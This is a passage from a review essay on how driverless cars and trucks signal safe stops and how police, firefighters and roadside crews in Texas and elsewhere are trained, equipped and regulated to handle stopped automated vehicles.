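Companies have nonetheless put other displays on the road. Waymo's roof dome helps passengers find their car and can show symbols that warn of a crossing pedestrian or an opening door. Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on how their cars move. None of the displays Tran and colleagues describe indicates that a car has finished a safe stop and will stay there.

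### Trucks with nobody to place a triangle

Signals fixed to the vehicle have limits when a driverless truck stops on a motorway, because there is nobody to place warning devices on the road behind it. US federal rules require the driver of a stopped commercial truck to switch on the hazard lights at once and put out these devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the devices stand about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck.

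Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration in 2023 to let the trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of warning triangles. The agency refused in December 2024 because it was not satisfied that the beacons would be as safe as the triangles. In October 2025 it gave Aurora a three-month waiver.

Beacons start flashing as soon as the truck stops, while a truck driver may take several minutes to set out triangles and has to walk beside fast traffic to do it. But triangles also mark the road leading up to the truck. At 65 mph, an approaching driver passes the farthest one about two seconds before reaching the trailer. If a bend or the crest of a hill hides the truck, it may also hide a beacon on the cab, but a triangle farther back can still be visible.

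Triangles and beacons both warn drivers early that a lane is blocked, which the driver who hit a stranded taxi in Wuhan did not know in time. But a flashing beacon does not show an officer who later walks up to a stopped truck whether it is about to pull away.

### Dedicated signals or position and motion

Critics of external displays argue that people already interpret vehicles by their movement. Tran and colleagues summarise the other objections: new displays compete for limited attention, manufacturers design them in too many ways, and people may rely on them too much. There is good evidence that movement matters. In an on-road experiment by Şahin Ippoliti (2023), acceleration and deceleration cues changed drivers' decisions about who should go first. In Hub's experiment, the way the shuttle braked influenced what people thought of the stop, but its conventional lights had no clear effect.

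Movement also costs nothing extra, and bystanders don't need to be taught what it means. Pulling in to the kerb gets the car out of the way, which a lamp cannot do.

But the argument for relying on movement as a signal is weaker once the vehicle has stopped. Colley and colleagues chose yielding for their experiment because that is when movement becomes ambiguous. A car may be slowing to give way, as a precaution or because its driving system is uncertain what to do. A stationary car, even one at the kerb, is more ambiguous still.

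Supporters of displays say that lights and text can convey what movement cannot, such as whether the automated system is on. By the same reasoning, displays could show whether a halted car may still move. Brake lights and turn signals began as optional additions to hand signals before regulators standardised them, and manufacturers still vary their shape within fixed limits on colour and flashing. Tran and colleagues recommend a similar approach for automated vehicles, with a small set of signals that are the same everywhere and room for variation beyond that.

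For safe stops, the best case is for using both the car's movement and a signal. The manoeuvre should look deliberate and end out of traffic where possible, and one standard signal should then show whether the car may move again. None of the experiments described here tested that signal. A suitable test would begin with cars already stopped in the road, some yielding, some waiting for remote help and some shut down. Participants would have to decide, without any briefing, whether to walk in front of them. Some of the cars would then have to drive off so that the researchers could tell who had been right.

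## What first responders report and what they are taught

Police officers, firefighters and roadside crews can't always wait to see what a stopped driverless vehicle does, because they may have to get it out of the way. Their accounts cover what someone needs to know before walking up to the vehicle, opening the door and moving it, which the experiments leave out.

*First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that the Texas A&M Transportation Institute led for the state's transport department, TxDOT. In November and December 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 10 organisations online, for about an hour each. The responders came from state highway patrols and from HERO, a Texas programme whose contractors help stranded motorists and clear crashes. The others included a judge, a practising lawyer, representatives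 of two automated-vehicle companies, and federal, state and city officials.

In spring 2024 the project also held a two-day summit with 57 people from 36 organisations. Ten came from law enforcement, five from fire and ambulance services, and 17 from the automated-vehicle industry. In the exit survey, one participant complained that the industry had sometimes taken over the conversation.

Many of the responders interviewed had never dealt with a driverless car on the job. HERO staff had not encountered one, and one described their knowledge as "Very basic… what is reported in the press". The companies had not offered them training. This lack of knowledge is serious because HERO crews often reach a stranded vehicle before the police do.

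### What responders could not tell from outside

The responders' most basic complaint was that they could not tell whether the automated system was driving. Officers may need to approach a car differently if software controls it, even when someone is sitting inside. Some interviewees suggested a coloured light on the outside, similar to a marker lamp. One thought the problem was smaller, at least for traffic stops, because pulling cars over is dangerous anyway and the police could send a citation to a driverless car's owner instead.

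Summit participants asked for a quick and reliable way to tell when a stopped car is immobile and safe to approach, which a lamp showing only that the system is on would not provide. They discussed whether a backup power supply could cut in and suddenly move a vehicle. They also wanted a light or a spoken reply to confirm that a car had understood an officer's instruction. Some companies had fitted only a one-way microphone, so their remote staff could hear the officer and move the vehicle but could not answer.

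Vehicles from different companies respond differently to trouble. Some pull over and wait for remote assistance or a crew, others stop in the road, and a few try to find a way through, which has taken them into active emergency scenes. Trefz and colleagues conclude that responders don't know what to expect from any particular vehicle.

Responders would face other problems even if they read every stop correctly. Remote assistants generally can't drive the car, so they have to send a person or a tow truck, which some interviewees said could take a long time. During training sessions, police officers and firefighters could not switch the vehicles to manual driving until remote staff approved it. The restriction exists because anyone can claim to be a firefighter, and the companies had no consistent way to check. HERO crews normally ask a driver's permission before moving a car, but did not know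 whom to ask when there was no driver.

### How far these accounts can be trusted

Interviews are good evidence of which procedures responders lack, but weak evidence of how often anyone misjudges a stopped car. Trefz and colleagues list both challenges that responders had experienced and ones they only expected. Their sample is small and not random.

People also can't report mistakes they don't know they've made. In the summit's final session on law enforcement, several participants learned that they had wrongly believed all the major companies present ran fully automated vehicles. If a researcher had asked them the day before how well they understood the vehicles, they might have sounded confident. An officer who has walked up to two paused cars, neither of which moved, will remember two safe approaches, even if the cars could have moved.

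Records from elsewhere support some of the complaints. Summit participants said that reaching an operator could take too long, and San Francisco's dispatchers had the same problem during the blackout twenty months later. Nobody has published comparable records of how often an officer wrongly thought a car had shut down. Researchers could collect them by asking officers after an incident what they had expected the car to do, then comparing the answers with the car's log.

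Surveys of the public are even less informative about stops. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. Such opinions don't show whether respondents could tell a paused car from a parked one.

### What Texas teaches its responders

The Texas project produced three documents for responders in February 2025. TxDOT's *Texas Automated Vehicle Recognition Guide for First Responders* (2025) helps them identify a vehicle and its operator from photographs and descriptions of its parts, with generic drawings where companies supplied no pictures. A contact sheet lists operators' emergency numbers, though some operators did not provide one. The main document, TxDOT's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025), covers 19 situations, from routine traffic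 stops to battery fires. It starts with three steps: recognise the vehicle, contact the operator and assess the situation.

For a traffic stop of a car with no safety driver, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Stop the car in the usual way and identify the operator from its markings, its registration or the recognition guide.
2. Park the patrol car safely with its warning lights on. If there are passengers, tell them through the loudspeaker why the car has been stopped and ask them to stay inside.
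3. Get confirmation from the operator that the car will not move. Do not approach it before then.
4. Walk up with caution, still watching for movement.
5. Find the registration and insurance papers, with the remote operator's help if necessary.
6. If it would be unsafe for the car to continue, ask the operator to send staff to collect it.

In this procedure, the officer asks someone whether the car will move instead of judging by its appearance. This is sensible, given the evidence that people find it hard to tell what a stopped car will do. The fourth step shows that the guide does not fully rely on the operator's word. The officer who tried the door of a Cruise car in April 2022 began by walking up to it, and the car drove off soon afterwards.

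A separate procedure covers a car that ignores instructions and puts people in danger. If there is time, responders should contact the operator, box the car in with their own vehicles and keep everyone away. If they can't block it and the danger is immediate, the guide tells them to bump it with a vehicle, on the grounds that highly automated vehicles should stop after any collision or damage.

An officer who has just bumped a driverless car should not assume that it will stay where it is. A Cruise car set off again after hitting a pedestrian in October 2023, though other companies' cars may behave differently. Boxing the car in is more reliable because it works whatever the software does, but it puts another vehicle in the road.

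The guide's recommendations come from existing police and fire procedures, operators' plans and the summit discussions. Trefz and colleagues proposed testing the recommendations in simulated incidents with real responders and working vehicles. Such tests could show whether an officer under pressure makes the call before walking up to the car.

### What operators teach about their own vehicles

Many operators also write plans for police and fire crews on how to handle their vehicles. Trefz and colleagues scored nine of these plans and rated Waymo's highest, partly because its layout and bold text lead readers straight to the steps for keeping the car stationary. Waymo's plan also gives the responder hotline in four prominent places.

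Zoox, which runs robotaxis, warns in its plan that flashing hazard lights do not mean that the vehicle is leaving autonomous mode. An officer used to ordinary cars could easily assume that they do, since a driver who has pulled over with the hazard lights on has usually finished driving. Rules in the EU and China rely on the same lights to mark a safe stop. The plan can correct this misunderstanding among responders who read it, but not among pedestrians.

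Torc Robotics, a developer of driverless trucks, gives responders a two-page sheet on how to identify its truck, tell whether the automated system is on, switch it off and find the high-voltage parts. A later guide adds pictures for checking the system's status and instructions for an emergency manual override. An early draft from Volkswagen's driverless-vehicle company mostly told responders to wait for company staff, and referred to instructions for disabling the system that had not yet been written. A crew taught to override a Torc truck might lose time looking for a similar control on a Volkswagen, while one taught to wait might leave a truck blocking the road unnecessarily.

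A car that has been safely immobilised can still be dangerous to cut open. Firefighters often free people trapped in a wreck by cutting the posts that hold up the roof and removing it. On Waymo's cars and many others, a high-power cable runs along the top of the passenger compartment, so Waymo's plan outlines in red the zones that crews must not cut.

Moving a vehicle by hand is becoming harder to teach as designs change. In March 2026, responders in Austin took the wheel of a stalled Waymo and steered it aside. But TxDOT notes that some Level 4 vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals. In September 2026, Austin crews trained on Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi designed without either (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). Officers who know how to drive a Waymo out of the way will need a different method for such a car.

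### Rules that put a person within reach

Until recently, Texas could only ask companies for a first-responder plan, because state law barred agencies and cities from regulating automated vehicles. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies that carry goods or passengers commercially must now file a plan with the state's Department of Public Safety and obtain an authorisation, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a sheet for police from the state's motor vehicle department. Enforcement began on 28 May 2026, as the department had announced in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

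The requirement seems to have led some companies to share their plans. Seven companies, including Aurora and PlusAI, never answered when the Texas researchers asked for theirs. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a web page dated 27 February, lists 18 plans from 16 companies, including those two.

Texas requires companies to show that their vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails, according to FOX 4's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). A car that stops in a traffic lane could meet that requirement unless Texas defines the condition more strictly than SAE International does.

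Other states differ in what a plan must explain. Trefz and colleagues reprint the rules, though some may have changed since. California required companies testing driverless cars to explain how to recognise that the autonomous mode is on and how to make sure that it has been switched off. The second explanation is more useful to a responder about to reach under the bumper. Massachusetts required a copy of the plan in the vehicle, which responders can use only if they can open the door. Mississippi's requirement was due to lapse on 1 July 2026 unless legislators renewed it.

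California's 30-second limit for answering first responders' calls took effect in July 2026, but the rule doesn't limit how long a car may stay in the way. *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026) reports that Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue traffic citations to manufacturers and requires emergency geofencing, which keeps vehicles out of a marked area.

A newer law, Senate Bill 1246, deals with the obstruction itself. It lets local authorities impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and it requires operators to provide stronger support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The threshold is high enough that a company would apparently owe no penalty if firefighters pushed its car aside after ten minutes.

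The United States has no national standard for encounters between driverless vehicles and emergency crews. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA urged developers to fix the problem, and later that month Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to create standard procedures for these encounters, according to Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

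### Training, phone lines and who pays for them

Unlike new lamps, training and a hotline work with vehicles already on the road. A remote employee may also know why the car has stopped and can often say whether it is about to move, which no existing external signal does reliably. Company representatives told the Texas researchers that in-person sessions cleared up misconceptions better than videos, and some favoured a law making responder training compulsory.

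But an officer who follows the Texas procedure can't approach the car until the operator confirms by phone that it will stay still. In the San Francisco blackout, that could have meant a long wait on hold. In Wuhan, where the cars had lost their connection, staff who answered the phone might have known no more than the caller. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that assumes communications will fail and remote assistants and retrieval crews will be overwhelmed. Responders need a way to secure a car without a call, such as boxing it in or using a manual shut-off in the same place on every vehicle.

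Training also takes up working hours. In a hypothetical city with 1,500 police officers, giving every officer a one-hour session on each of five fleets' vehicles would take 7,500 hours, nearly four years of one officer's working time, before any refresher courses. Trefz and colleagues warn that there may eventually be more separate plans than responders can learn. They suggest a single guidebook that groups similar vehicles, as the standard North American handbook does for hazardous chemicals.

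Responders also spend time on the incidents. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. Firefighters move the cars and dispatchers wait on hold, which supports his claim that responders are helping the companies, but nobody in these accounts has added up the hours. Companies pay for some of the training. One proposal in the Texas project would let states use federal road-safety grants for the training, which would spare city budgets but leave the cost with taxpayers.

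HERO contractors also lack the protection from lawsuits that Texas law gives government employees. They suggested asking motorists to sign a liability waiver before helping them, but an empty car has nobody on board to sign.

These arrangements do little for passers-by. Texas gives its contact sheet only to responders. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process in June, but it is for reporting serious safety concerns, not for getting a car moved. The woman stuck among Waymo cars in May 2026 called 911.

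Kansas comes closest to including passers-by. Its law requires a plan to state on which side of the vehicle the support staff's contact details are readily visible, which implies that they are on the outside. Some robotaxi companies already put a scannable code on the windows so that responders can reach a remote assistant. If everyone could use such a line, calls could overload it when many vehicles stop at once, so responders would need their own. Staff could not safely let a stranger drive, but they could look through the car's cameras, tell the caller whether it was about to move, and keep it still while the caller walked past.
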